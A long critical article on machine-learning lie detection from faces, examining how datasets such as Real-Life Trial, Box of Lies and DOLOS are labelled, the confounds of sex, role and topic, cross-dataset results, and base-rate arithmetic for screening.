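Courts seem to offer a way round this, because a trial ends with an official decision. Researchers at the University of Michigan used such decisions to label the 121 clips in the Real-Life Trial collection, 61 as deceptive and 60 as truthful. Lin and colleagues count 56 speakers, 21 women and 35 men, aged 16 to 60. The clips come from well-known trials such as Jodi Arias's, from police interrogations and crime programmes, and from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.

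The labels depend on who is speaking and how the case ended.

| Speaker | Label | What could make the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant found guilty | Deceptive | The jury convicted an innocent person, or this particular statement is true |
| Witness who supported a guilty suspect | Deceptive | The witness sincerely believed the suspect |
| Witness or suspect describing facts that the police had verified | Truthful | The police made a mistake |
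| Defendant found not guilty | Truthful | A guilty person went free because the evidence fell short |
| Exonerated person | Truthful | The person is innocent but lied about something else |

The deceptive clips from a trial often show the defendant, while the truthful clips show witnesses. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising people accused of a crime. Some suspects appear in both kinds of clip, which controls for identity, but they are denying the crime in the deceptive clip and answering a question about an established fact in the truthful one. An innocent suspect would probably also look more tense when denying the crime.

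Truthful and deceptive recordings also differ in what people talk about. Şen and colleagues print a truthful transcript in which a witness describes lying face down on a wooden floor while others rummaged through the house. In a deceptive transcript, the speaker denies any involvement in a woman's disappearance. When the researchers ranked words by how strongly they indicated deception, "not" came first, while "then", "started" and "through" indicated truth. They concluded that deceptive speakers often concentrate on denying accusations and truthful ones on explaining past events, but innocent defendants deny accusations too. The difference in content could also affect facial measurements, because saying "no, I did not" moves the mouth differently from telling a story. Several lip movements were among the most informative action units in their analysis.

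### What a verdict can establish

A guilty verdict means a jury or judge found the case proved. If the verdict is correct and the only dispute was over who did the killing, a defendant who said "I had nothing to do with it" was almost certainly lying, because people generally know whether they have killed someone. The verdict doesn't show whether the same defendant lied about an argument the week before. If the defendant admitted the killing but claimed self-defence, a conviction doesn't prove that the defendant didn't believe that claim.

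An acquittal establishes less than a conviction, because it may mean only that the evidence left room for doubt. An exoneration is usually better evidence that a claim of innocence was true. Televised pleas for missing relatives have a similar imbalance, since BBC Science Focus' *How to crack the subtle body language of liars* describes the unconvicted pleaders only as "likely telling the truth".

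Şen and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know for certain whether each clip is truthful. They therefore relabelled the collection by person, treating everyone found guilty as deceptive and everyone acquitted or exonerated as truthful. This fits the verdicts better, since a court decides whether a person is guilty, not whether each statement is a lie. But the classifier then uses measurements averaged over all of a person's clips, which for a convicted suspect may include truthful answers. The labels also still depend on the verdicts being right, an assumption Şen and colleagues state. Their introduction cites 873 exonerations in the United States between 1989 and 2012.

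Random mistakes in the labels would make a good lie detector look worse than it is. Suppose it judges a share *a* of statements correctly, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong for unrelated reasons. The share of its answers that match the labels is then

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a detector that is right 80% of the time would score 74%, and a perfect detector would score 90%. A classifier that matches 99% of such labels must be reproducing most of the wrong ones, so it can't be relying only on whether the person is lying.

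Jurors watch the defendant's face, so their verdicts are not fully independent of the behaviour that a classifier measures, and their mistakes may not be random. The Faculty Lounge's *Lie Detection Software Learns from Real Court Cases*, a post on a law blog, argues that the Michigan program learned which people jurors had mistrusted. If jurors tend to disbelieve people who scowl, they will convict some innocent people who scowl, and a classifier trained on the verdicts will associate scowling with lying. It will then score well on other verdicts because they reflect the same bias. The objection is weaker for clips whose labels rest on police checks or exonerations.

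### From 75% to 99%

*Lie-detecting software uses real court case data* (2015), a university announcement, reports that the university's prototype was up to 75% accurate "as defined by trial outcomes", while people scored just above 50%. Later papers reported much higher figures, some as high as 99%. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports 88% for its own method and 67% to 87% for earlier ones. Many of these systems also use sound or transcripts, so their scores don't show how much information comes from the face.

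Şen and colleagues tested facial features separately, leaving out one person at a time. A neural network was 81% accurate when it used expressions and head movements that two people had coded by eye. When OpenFace measured the action units automatically, accuracy was between 54% and 62%, depending on the classifier. Always answering "truthful" would have been 59% accurate, since 35 of the 59 people they counted were labelled truthful.

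One possible reason for the gap is that people can read a face in poor courtroom video better than software can. OpenFace found no face in four clips. Another is that the coders' impressions of the speaker may have influenced their coding. Someone who recognises a famous murder trial, or finds the defendant unconvincing, might be quicker to code an ambiguous expression as a scowl. The coding left room for judgement, as the two coders agreed on the general expression of the face in 66% of the clips they both coded (kappa = 0.33).

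The collection is also small enough for a supposed cue to lying to reverse. According to the 2015 announcement, liars moved their hands more, but Şen and colleagues later reported that truth-tellers did.

Their comparison with human judges is weaker than it looks, because the judges seem to have been scored on only 13 people. Three judges watched the full videos and averaged 72% accuracy, against 73% for the fully automatic system, which used the face, voice and words. Every accuracy reported for an individual judge is a multiple of one thirteenth, such as 69.23% or 76.92%, and no whole number of correct answers out of 59 gives those percentages.

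### Calling every woman a liar

At the University of Cambridge, Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes (2022), in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, investigated how much of the reported success could come from the speaker's sex. Mambreyan, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, reports that 64.5% of the women's clips and 26.7% of the men's were labelled lies. That gives these counts:

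| | Labelled lies | Labelled truthful | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49 | 27 | 76 |
| Men | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Total | 61 | 60 | 121 |

A rule that labels every woman a liar and every man truthful, ignoring everything they say or do on camera, correctly classifies 82 of the 121 clips (49 lying women and 33 truthful men), or 68%. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 55%.

Mambreyan and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise the speaker's sex, without giving it any information about lying, and counted every answer of "female" as "lie" and every "male" as "truth". For comparison, they trained another classifier on the lie and truth labels. Both used measurements of how points in the picture move from frame to frame. The sex classifier was 64.6% accurate at telling lies from truth, and the one trained to detect lies was 57.4% accurate.

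The lie-trained classifier made more errors at its chosen threshold but was better at ranking lies above truths, with an AUC of 69.3% compared with 59.3%. Sex alone could account for nearly all of the 69.3%, because a program that recognised every speaker's sex perfectly would have an AUC of about 68% on these clips. The higher AUC is therefore not good evidence that the classifier had learned anything else.

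Sex bias explains less of the results with hand-coded expressions. Mambreyan tried seven types of classifier, which detected lies with 72% to 78% accuracy when trained on lies and 60% to 65% when trained to identify the speaker's sex. Perfect knowledge of sex gives only 68%, so the best of the lie-trained classifiers must have used something else. Mambreyan and colleagues conclude that bias in the datasets can explain the results of recent methods, but the sex bias they measured can't explain published accuracies of 99% without other differences, such as the speaker's identity or role in the trial.

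Much of the sex bias seems to come from a few women who appear in many deceptive clips. When Şen and colleagues counted each person once, 11 of 23 women and 13 of 36 men were deceptive. Calling every woman a liar and every man truthful would then be correct for 34 of 59 people, or 58%, slightly worse than calling everyone truthful. Testing the classifier on one left-out person at a time doesn't solve this problem if each clip is still scored separately. A classifier that has learned to associate women with lying will be right about most clips of a left-out woman who appears in many deceptive ones.

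Bag-of-Lies, whose participants chose when to lie, was biased with respect to sex too. Mambreyan and colleagues also tested leading methods on a dataset without this bias, and the methods did no better than chance. This would be expected if the earlier successes had depended on bias. The result is less conclusive if the people in the unbiased dataset had little reason to lie well, because a method that works only on serious lies would fail there too.

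### Removing the speaker's identity

Ngô and colleagues tried to keep a classifier from using the speaker's appearance by giving it only expression and head position. It was 68% accurate on new people from Real-Life Trial, compared with 47% to 59% for the other automatic methods they tested.

This answers part of the objection, since the classifier never receives the speaker's skin colour or bone structure. But men and women may also move their faces differently, and the results from the sex classifiers trained on hand-coded expressions suggest that these movements can reveal a person's sex. Ngô and colleagues report results separately for women and men, so readers can estimate how the system treated each group.

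| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that were lies | 63% | 26% |
| Lies that the system flagged | 77% | 50% |
| Truths that the system flagged | 42% | 29% |
| System's accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Accuracy of calling every woman a liar and every man truthful | 63% | 74% |

Across both groups, the simple rule was correct for about 67% of the clips, compared with 68% for the system. For men, the system did worse than a program that always answers "truthful".

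However, the system flagged lies more often than truths within each sex, which it couldn't have done by recognising sex alone. The difference among men depends on about 12 lies and could easily be chance. The difference among women is larger, but many of their clips come from the same few people. Even if the difference among women is real, it could reflect the contrast between a defendant denying a crime and a witness describing one, because removing the speaker's identity doesn't change what the speaker is doing. A better test would compare guilty and innocent defendants of the same sex answering the same accusation.

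### A game show with a polygraph

Television offers more consistent recordings. Shen and colleagues used the American game show *The Moment of Truth*, where contestants could win up to $500,000 by answering embarrassing questions honestly. Before the show, each contestant answered 50 questions while connected to a polygraph, which records bodily responses such as pulse and sweating. The host then asked 21 of the same questions in front of an audience. The game ended if a contestant gave an answer that the polygraph had marked as a lie.

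The labels in the fear study therefore come from another lie detector, the polygraph. Şen and colleagues note that both the device and the people who interpret it introduce errors and bias into polygraph decisions. Honest contestants who were upset by a question might have failed the test, and their clips would then be labelled as lies. If they were just as upset on stage, a program that recognises fear would flag them and appear to be right. The face and the polygraph may agree only because both respond to emotion. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the debate over polygraphs and suggest using *Golden Balls* instead, a game show in which the players' choices reveal whether they had been truthful.

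The game's rules create a confound that accurate labels would not remove. A lie ended the game, so each contestant's lie was their last answer, and the questions became more personal as the game went on. The truthful footage combined all of a contestant's earlier answers, including the easy ones, and averaged 105.5 seconds per person, against 7.8 seconds for lies. A classifier could separate lies from truthful answers by detecting how people react to the most embarrassing question.

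The contestants' last honest answers would make a better comparison, since they came just before the lie and the questions were nearly as personal. Shen and colleagues used these answers in a separate test with 30 students, who correctly judged 69% of the first honest answers, 64% of the last honest answers and 34% of the lies. Shen and colleagues didn't report a similar comparison for the classifiers.

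The measurements also fit the fear theory less well than the study's title suggests. Of seven facial movements associated with fear, six were weaker on average when contestants lied. The sideways stretch of the lips showed the clearest difference, averaging 0.08 in lies and 0.14 in truthful answers. Shen and colleagues had predicted that liars would suppress their fear and so show it more briefly, and the lip stretch was briefer in lies. But contestants may have talked more in the truthful footage, and talking stretches the lips.

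They also found that the left and right eyebrows moved less in step during lies. This difference was large, but they compared recordings of very different lengths, which could have affected the measure. Matching each lie with an equally long section of honest footage would help rule that out.

Testing on one contestant at a time gave the classifier an average accuracy of 90%. Truthful answers made up 93% of the original frames.

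### Celebrities telling tall stories

The comedy shows have much more reliable labels. Soldner, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea collected 25 videos for *Box of Lies*, all of a game that the American host Jimmy Fallon plays with his guests. A player opens a box, looks at an object that the opponent can't see, and describes it truthfully or falsely. The opponent sees the player's face through a hole in a dividing wall and guesses whether the description is true. The object is then revealed, which shows whether the player lied.

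Soldner and colleagues assume the stakes are high because the players want to win in front of a large audience. But a celebrity who loses gets a laugh, and nobody blames the players for lying. Exaggerated suspicion and badly hidden smiles are part of the entertainment, so a classifier may learn how these performers act out a bluff.

The labels of individual utterances are less certain than the outcome of a round. Players lied in 39 of the 68 rounds (57%), but 82% of the utterances are labelled deceptive, leaving only 187 truthful ones. The second figure is higher because the annotators labelled an utterance deceptive unless it described the object accurately. Questions, jokes and laughter can therefore be labelled deceptive, even though none of them is a false statement. One example is a question about whether the opponent has heard of the Backstreet Boys.

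The dataset is also poorly suited to studying faces. Guo and colleagues found that 537 of the clips didn't show the speaker's face, and that some others had someone else's voice. Fallon appears in far more clips than any guest, so a classifier can learn a lot about his habits in particular.

Guo and colleagues built a larger collection, DOLOS, from 84 episodes of a British comedy panel show. A contestant reads out a surprising claim about their life from a card, for example that they once passed a toilet roll under a cubicle wall to Madonna. The other team asks questions and guesses whether the story is true, and then the contestant reveals the answer. The researchers extracted 1,675 clips of 213 people, each 2 to 19 seconds long and with the face clearly visible. Of these, 899 are deceptive and 776 truthful, so always answering "lie" would be 54% accurate.

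These labels are probably as reliable as any in the field, although a false story may contain true details. But contestants with false stories have to invent answers to questions that truthful contestants can answer from memory. Truthful contestants may also try to look dishonest, because their team wins if the opponents guess wrong. As in the Joker experiment, a classifier may therefore learn from truthful people imitating liars.

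The best method using only the face was 61.4% accurate, with an AUC of 58.9%. Classifiers that used only action units reached 57.5%. Adding audio raised accuracy to 64.8%, and training the system to predict hand-coded expressions and speech features simultaneously raised it to 66.8%.

Guo and colleagues don't say whether the same person's clips could appear in both the training and test data of their main test. People averaged nearly eight clips each, and every clip from a round had the same label, so a classifier could benefit from recognising a face or a jacket. In another test, they trained on men and tested on women, then did the reverse, so nobody appeared in both sets. Accuracy from the face alone fell to 59.4% and the AUC to 54.9%. Part of the drop may come from having less training data or from differences between men's and women's expressions. Still, even on a show where everyone's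 job is to bluff, the face alone was only a weak indication of who was lying.

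## Tests on people and settings the system has not seen

A classifier that scores 61% on a comedy panel show may have learned something about lying or only about that show. A cross-dataset test helps to tell which. Researchers train the classifier on recordings from one study and test it on recordings from another, so the people, room, camera and task all change. Its accuracy should stay above the majority-class rate if it has learned how lying shows on the face, but fall towards that rate if it has learned only the conditions of a single dataset.

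Failure on new people or in new settings counts against a classifier as a general lie detector, because it would be used on people and in places missing from its training data. But the failure doesn't prove that the face carries no information, because the cut-off may be in the wrong place. In the earlier bell-curve example, a cut-off halfway between the average lie and the average truth gave 69% accuracy. Suppose harsher light in the new recordings raises everyone's score by two standard deviations. The old cut-off now flags 99% of lies and 93% of truths, and accuracy falls to 53%. But a random lie still outscores a random truth 76% of the time, as before. This percentage is the AUC, and reporting it alongside the accuracy can help readers distinguish a misplaced cut-off from a lost signal.

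Success on a new dataset is weaker evidence than failure, because the two datasets can share a confound. On both *Box of Lies* and the British panel show behind DOLOS, players with a false story have to make things up, and everyone is trying to be funny. A classifier trained on one show could succeed on the other by detecting improvisation rather than deceit. Success is stronger evidence when the datasets have different confounds. A classifier trained on invented stories would be worth testing on people like Shuster's senders, who only had to say one of two words and had nothing to invent.

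### Game shows, courtrooms and laboratories

Camara, Maul and colleagues (2022), in *Can lies be faked?*, tested whether low-stakes lies could be used to train a detector for high-stakes ones. They used 110 clips from the Real-Life Trial collection and 93 rounds of *Box of Lies*, edited so that only the speaker appeared. They trained a video network, without sound, on one set or both. The last row of the table is calculated from the numbers of men and women they report.

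| | Tested on trials | Tested on *Box of Lies* |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on trials | 68.6% | 44.1% |
| Trained on *Box of Lies* | 58.6% | 55.9% |
| Trained on both | 56.8% | 62.9% |
| Calling every woman a liar and every man truthful | 70% | 43% |

The top and bottom rows closely match. Women lie more often than men in the trial clips and less often in the game show. A network that had learned only to recognise women would therefore do well on the trial clips and worse than chance on the game show, as this network did. The match doesn't prove that the network relied on sex, but it shows how a cross-dataset test can expose a shortcut when the confound is reversed in the new data.

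The network trained on the game show did better on trials than on the game show. Camara and colleagues conclude that low-stakes recordings are acceptable for training a classifier to detect high-stakes lies, though they warn against generalising from two datasets. Always answering "truthful" would have scored 52% on the trials, only seven points below the network, and a difference that small on 110 clips could easily be chance, especially as one person appears in 21 of them. Adding the game-show clips to the trial clips also cut accuracy on trials from 69% to 57%. If both sets contained the same signs of lying, the extra examples should have helped. Some of the drop may be due to the researchers' computer, which could process only one clip at a time.

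Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran many more such tests in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* and reported results for the face and the voice separately. They trained classifiers on courtroom clips, Bag-of-Lies or the Miami University database, then tested them on the datasets left out of training and on 101 cleaned clips from *Box of Lies*. When they trained on one dataset and used one kind of input, average accuracy was 54.5% to 55.4% for the face and 53.4% to 53.6% for the voice.

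The Miami statements are the most informative test, because half of them are lies and neither the speaker's identity nor a friendly tone indicates which ones. No classifier using a single kind of input exceeded 57% accuracy on them. When the researchers trained on the courtroom clips and Bag-of-Lies together, accuracy was 49% to 54%.

Of the benchmark's 72 combinations of input, method and training schedule, the best averaged 60.8%. It used two kinds of facial measurement, without sound, and trained on several datasets in turn. Four of the seven tests in that average also used *Box of Lies*. Players lied in 57% of that game's original rounds, so a program that always answered "lie" might have scored nearly as well on those four tests.

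After training on the two laboratory datasets, a network that received the raw sound labelled 64% to 69% of the courtroom clips correctly, depending on the training schedule, while networks that received the face scored 45% to 60%. The sound may carry information that the face does not, including the words themselves. But a voice also reveals the speaker's sex, which is enough to score about 70% on these trials. Bag-of-Lies has a sex bias too, and if it runs in the same direction, the network could have learned this shortcut from the laboratory data and applied it to the courtroom clips.

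### Two open competitions

In 2025 some of the same researchers turned the cross-dataset test into a competition. Lin and colleagues report that 21 teams submitted results. The teams trained on the courtroom, Bag-of-Lies and Miami recordings, and the first stage tested their systems on *Box of Lies*. The winner of the final stage reached 62.4% accuracy with an F1 score of 43.9. The runner-up reached 60.4% accuracy with an F1 score of 57.0.

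Lin and colleagues don't describe the final test set. The published percentages fit a set of 599 clips, of which the winning system labelled 374 (62%) correctly. Given those percentages and the F1 scores, the more common label could have applied to anywhere from 50% to 74% of the clips. The winning system may therefore have been less accurate than a program that gave every clip that label.

The 2026 competition added *Box of Lies* to the training data and used 382 clips from DOLOS for the first stage. Zhu and colleagues report that the winner among 18 teams reached 71.35% accuracy with an F1 of 63.9. The second-place team had 57.62% accuracy but an F1 of only 7.69, and the third-place team had 57.22% accuracy and an F1 of 11.31.

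A system that gives almost everyone the same label can have a respectable accuracy and a tiny F1. Suppose 44 of 100 clips are lies, and a program flags two of them and calls the other 98 clips truthful. It labels those two lies and all 56 truthful clips correctly, so its accuracy is 58%. Because it misses 42 lies, its F1 is 4 / (4 + 42), or 8.7%. These figures are invented, but they are close to those of the second-placed team.

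The real majority-class rate is missing from the competition report, but the scores set limits on it. Let A be a system's accuracy and F its F1 score, both written as fractions. The clips that it correctly placed in the class measured by F1 make up this share of the test set:

F(1 − A) / 2(1 − F)

The second-placed system's correct answers in the class that F1 measures make up 1.8% of all clips. Its other correct answers, 55.9% of all clips, were in the other class, so that class makes up at least 56% of the test set. For the winner, the first share is 25%, so the other class makes up at most 75%. A program that always gave the more common answer would therefore have scored between 56% and 75%. The second-placed system beat that program by at most two points and found no more than 7% of the clips in the class that F1 measures.

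It isn't clear which class that is. Zhu and colleagues define F1 as a measure of how well a system detects lies, but they code truthful clips as 1, the value that scoring software often treats as the class to detect. The second-placed system may have labelled nearly everyone truthful or nearly everyone a liar. It may also have retained some ability to rank lies above truths, with only its cut-off wrong, but the organisers report no AUC to check this.

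The winner's accuracy of 71.35% is somewhere between 15 points above the majority-class rate and 3 points below it. It is implausible that the rate was at the top of its range, because the winner would then have had to identify every clip in the rarer class. If the rate was 58%, the winner correctly labelled 60% of the clips in the rarer class and 79% of the rest. That would be a real improvement on the other teams, and a lead of nearly 14 points is too large to attribute to luck among 18 entries.

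Zhu and colleagues don't say where the final clips came from, so it is harder to tell what the system transferred to. The score can't be for the 382 DOLOS clips, because 272 correct answers would give 71.20% and 273 would give 71.47%. A set of 1,246 clips fits all the published figures. If the final clips came from another game show, the winning system may have relied on a confound that the show shares with *Box of Lies*.

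The winning team's method starts with action units from OpenFace and estimates of emotion. For each stretch of video, fixed rules turn these measurements into phrases, such as one describing a movement as "clearly active". A large language model uses the phrases to write a paragraph about possible signs of deception and to rate mental load, conflict between emotions, and suppression of emotion. The system combines this material with other information from the video and the sound. The team reasoned that a network trained on few examples shouldn't have to learn from scratch what each facial movement means.

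This approach brings outside knowledge to a small dataset, which may explain why it transferred better. However, that knowledge consists of what people have written about lying, much of which is wrong or describes states that honest people also experience. The competition report includes no tests with parts of the system removed, so the gain could come from the face, the voice or how the system combines them.

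According to Zhu and colleagues, the second-placed team used only the face. It filtered the measurements to remove background variation and added gradient reversal, a training method that penalises a network for features that reveal which dataset a clip came from. In the 2024 benchmark, gradient reversal had helped networks that used face images but made those that used action units less accurate. If a network's success depends mostly on features peculiar to each dataset, removing them may leave it with little useful information.

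### DecepGPT and DeceptionX

Two systems from 2026 produce a written explanation with each verdict. Both adapt a language model that can also process video and sound. *DecepGPT* describes a model that lists visual and vocal cues, reasons from them, and ends with "deceptive" or "truthful". To create its training examples, the researchers had other AI models describe existing clips and explain the answers, then had people correct the mistakes.

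Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DeceptionX*, trained their model in three stages. They first trained it to connect video and sound with descriptions of behaviour, and then to imitate written chains of reasoning. In the last stage, they rewarded it for correct verdicts and for evidence that resembled the reference descriptions. Their dataset, DeceptChain, has 6,960 annotations, but all 2,320 videos come from earlier datasets (DOLOS, Bag-of-Lies and the Miami database).

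Both teams trained on two of these datasets and tested on the third. The table compares the results with those from training and testing within one dataset.

| Tested on | Majority-class rate | DecepGPT, same dataset | DecepGPT, other two | DeceptionX, same dataset | DeceptionX, other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOLOS | 54% | 73% | 63% | 70% | 58% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 50% | 63% | 60% | 61% | 56% |
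| Miami | 50% | 61% | 57% | 61% | 56% |

In cross-dataset tests, DecepGPT averaged 60.1% and DeceptionX 57.0%, while older systems averaged between 53% and 54%. Each new system loses roughly half of its advantage over the majority-class rate when the dataset changes, so a good part of what it learned was specific to one set of recordings, but the rest transferred. DecepGPT's 63% on DOLOS is too far above the majority-class rate of 54%, on too many clips, to be due to chance.

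But lying may be confounded with invention in all three datasets, so signs of invention could transfer too. Neither team reports cross-dataset results for the face alone, and a model given audio can use pauses, tone of voice and possibly the words.

DecepGPT's transfer also depends heavily on two added components. One adjusts how the model combines a general pattern with the details of each clip, and the other pushes its visual and vocal predictions to agree with its final prediction. Without them, the cross-dataset average was 51.9%, about the same as always giving the more common answer. The researchers chose the strength of both components by experiment but don't say which clips they used. If those included the test clips, the 60.1% average is too high.

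The same team collected a dataset, T4-Deception, from versions of the television show *To Tell the Truth* in the United States, Germany, Vietnam and Bulgaria. On the show, three contestants claim to be the same person, and two of them are lying. All three talk about the same identity, which controls the topic well, but only the impostors have to invent a working life. The 1,695 clips, one per contestant, average 3.65 seconds.

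DecepGPT averaged 62.6% accuracy when the training and test clips came from the same country, and 57.7% when they came from different ones. Two-thirds of the clips from every country are lies, so unless the researchers balanced the test clips, which they don't mention doing, always answering "lie" would score 66.7%. The model scored below that in all 16 pairings of training and test country, though the researchers take the results as evidence that it generalises across cultures.

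They also report that the model relied mostly on video for Americans and mostly on sound for Vietnamese contestants, which they attribute to culture. Only 66 clips are Vietnamese, and they come from a different production with its own cameras and microphones, which could equally explain the difference.

An investigator can use the written explanations to check whether a speaker looked away or pressed their lips together, but not to establish that the movement has anything to do with lying.

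### General-purpose models as judges

Researchers can also keep a system from learning a dataset's quirks by not training it on that dataset. Instead, they can give a general-purpose AI model a video and ask whether the person is lying.

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of lie detection by Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. The studies varied the type and length of the communication, the proportion of lies, the persona the model adopted, and whether it received video or only sound. The model's highest accuracy was 57.7%, for truths and lies about feelings towards friends.

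In one of the studies, the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an account published by Michigan State University. With equal numbers of lies and truths, its accuracy would be 53%, and it would classify most statements as lies. But when people talked about friends, the model tended to classify them as truthful. The studies used more than 19,000 AI judges, but these were all versions of one model. Running it many times gives a precise measure of that model's behaviour but much less evidence about how a different model would behave.

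*Hidden in Plain Sight* tested two smaller video models without extra training. From the video alone, they scored 51% and 52% on courtroom clips and 50% on Miami statements. One model had an average F1 of 33.3 on the Miami statements, the same score a program would get by giving every clip the same label. When the models also received transcripts, they scored about 64% on the courtroom clips but 50% to 53% on the Miami statements.

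Part of the problem was that the models failed to detect visible gestures and expressions. One described a witness as having minimal hand gestures when human annotators had recorded complex hand movements and raised eyebrows. That model's developers recommend using 16 frames per video, and the other model was trained on video at two frames per second, so an expression that lasts a quarter of a second can fall between frames.

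*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal language models on recordings of Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their roles. The models judged each remark true, false or neutral (for questions and opinions). On remarks that were true or false, the best model, GPT-4o mini, was right 39% of the time in one set of games and 37% in another. Guessing between "true" and "false" would have scored about 50%, but the models often chose "neutral", which was always wrong for these remarks.

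Adding a picture of the speaker made GPT-4o mini slightly worse on these remarks in the first set, and asking it to analyse the face first reduced its accuracy from 39% to 32%. Removing the earlier conversation reduced it to 13%. The model therefore got its useful information from what people had said. But a single still frame is a poor test of facial behaviour, and using three frames didn't help. The labels are also imperfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced them from the hidden roles and the transcript, and people who checked a small sample agreed with 88% of them.

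Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is the most recent general-purpose model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Given video and sound but no training on these datasets, it scored 62% on DOLOS, 53% on Bag-of-Lies and 52% on the Miami statements. In the same study, GPT-4o scored 60%, 51% and 50%. *DecepGPT* reports 66%, 57% and 54% for GPT-4o from video alone, so differences of a few points between models may come from the instructions or the choice of frames.

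Both models did best on DOLOS, whose clips come from a well-known television programme. Their training data may have included descriptions of its episodes, or enough information about a celebrity they recognised to show whether the story was true. Courtroom clips have the same weakness because they include famous trials whose verdicts are widely reported online. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, GPT-4o labelled 80% of courtroom transcripts correctly when given examples to learn from, but only 56% of Miami transcripts, whose speakers are not famous.

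These models did poorly, but a newer one that processes every frame and the audio of a long interview might detect movements that these missed. Detecting them would help only if the movements differ between liars and truth-tellers. Action-unit classifiers already track small movements frame by frame, and they also do little better than chance on unfamiliar recordings. To test a new model fairly, researchers would need unpublished recordings of people who can't have been mentioned in its training data.

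## What a given accuracy means when few people lie

Most facial classifiers do little better than chance on recordings unlike their training data. Suppose someone builds a much better one that does respond to lying and, wherever people use it, correctly labels 75% of lies (its sensitivity) and 75% of truthful statements (its specificity). When it flags a traveller, the probability that the traveller is lying depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, the share of travellers who lie.

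### From accuracy to the meaning of a flag

Take 10,000 people, one in ten of whom lies.

1. There are 1,000 liars and 9,000 truthful people.
2. The detector flags 75% of the liars, which is 750 people.
3. It also flags 25% of the truthful people, which is 2,250.
4. Of the 3,000 people it flags, 750 are lying, or 25%.

The same steps work for any figures. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Liars whom the detector flags make up a share *sb* of everyone tested, and truthful people whom it flags make up (1 − c)(1 − b). The positive predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of both:

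P(lying | flag) = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule. It converts the chance that a liar sets off the detector, which researchers can measure in a laboratory, into the chance that someone who sets it off is a liar. The table applies it to 100,000 travellers.

| Travellers who lie | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 37,500 | 12,500 | 75% |
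| 1 in 10 | 7,500 | 22,500 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 750 | 24,750 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 75 | 24,975 | 0.3% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A flag always multiplies the odds that someone is lying by s / (1 − c), which is 3 here. Even odds become 3 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 1 to 333. A flag in the last row is some evidence of lying, but far too little to justify an accusation.

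If one person in 1,000 is lying, a group of 100,000 contains 100 liars and 99,900 truthful people. For half of its flags to be correct, a detector that flags 75 of the liars could wrongly flag only 75 of the truthful people, which requires a specificity of about 99.9%. Raising sensitivity to 100% while specificity stayed at 75% would hardly help, because only 100 of the 25,075 people flagged, or 0.4%, would be lying.

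Confirming such a specificity would also take a very large study. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.075%, researchers would have to test the classifier on about 4,000 truthful people and get no false alarms.

*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) applies Bayes' rule to the detector built for the European border project iBorderCtrl, using the developers' figures of 73.66% sensitivity and 75.55% specificity. If 5% of travellers lied, 13.69% of those the detector flagged would be lying. Among 1,000 travellers, it would catch about 37 of the 50 liars and wrongly flag about 232 of the 950 truthful ones. About one traveller in four would have to lie for half of those flagged to be liars.

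### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns the polygraph. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council examined whether federal agencies should use the device to screen employees for spies, particularly at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The council supposed that ten of 10,000 employees were spies and that the test had an accuracy index, or AUC, of 0.90, which it considered higher than anyone could expect from a real polygraph test.

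| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Threshold set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the first threshold, investigators would have to find eight spies among the 1,606 people who failed. With the second, only 41 people would fail, but most of the spies would keep their jobs and access to secrets. The second threshold would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9% achieved by passing everyone without a test.

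The National Research Council also applied the same hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83% and 98% of the suspects who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold, whereas between 95% and 99.5% of the employees who failed would be innocent. The council found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms per correct detection far more than accuracy or the threshold did.

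These calculations hold for any test with the same accuracy, but facial classifiers are much less accurate than the imaginary polygraph. The best face-only method that Guo and colleagues tried on the DOLOS panel-show clips had an AUC of 58.9%. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a test with that AUC would have to fail about 7,000 of the loyal employees to catch eight of the ten spies.

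### Ten answers from one person

An interview usually has more than one question, and each answer gives the detector another chance to make a mistake. Suppose its specificity is 90% for a single answer. If the errors are independent, a truthful person who gives ten answers has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being flagged at least once. With 12 questions, as in the border interviews that Khan and colleagues staged, the chance would be 72%.

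In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because some people habitually frown or blink a lot. If the errors always involved the same people, only 10% of truthful people would set off the detector, but they would do so on every answer, so asking them more questions would make them look guiltier.

Extra questions also make a liar more likely to be flagged, but they raise a truthful person's chance of being flagged by more. Suppose the detector catches 75% of lies, and a smuggler lies in one answer out of ten. The chance of at least one flag is then 90% for the smuggler and 65% for a truthful person. A flag on a single question multiplies the odds of lying by 7.5, but at least one flag in ten answers multiplies them by only 1.4. If one person in 1,000 is a smuggler, about 0.7% of the people flagged after one question are smugglers, compared with 0.1% after ten.

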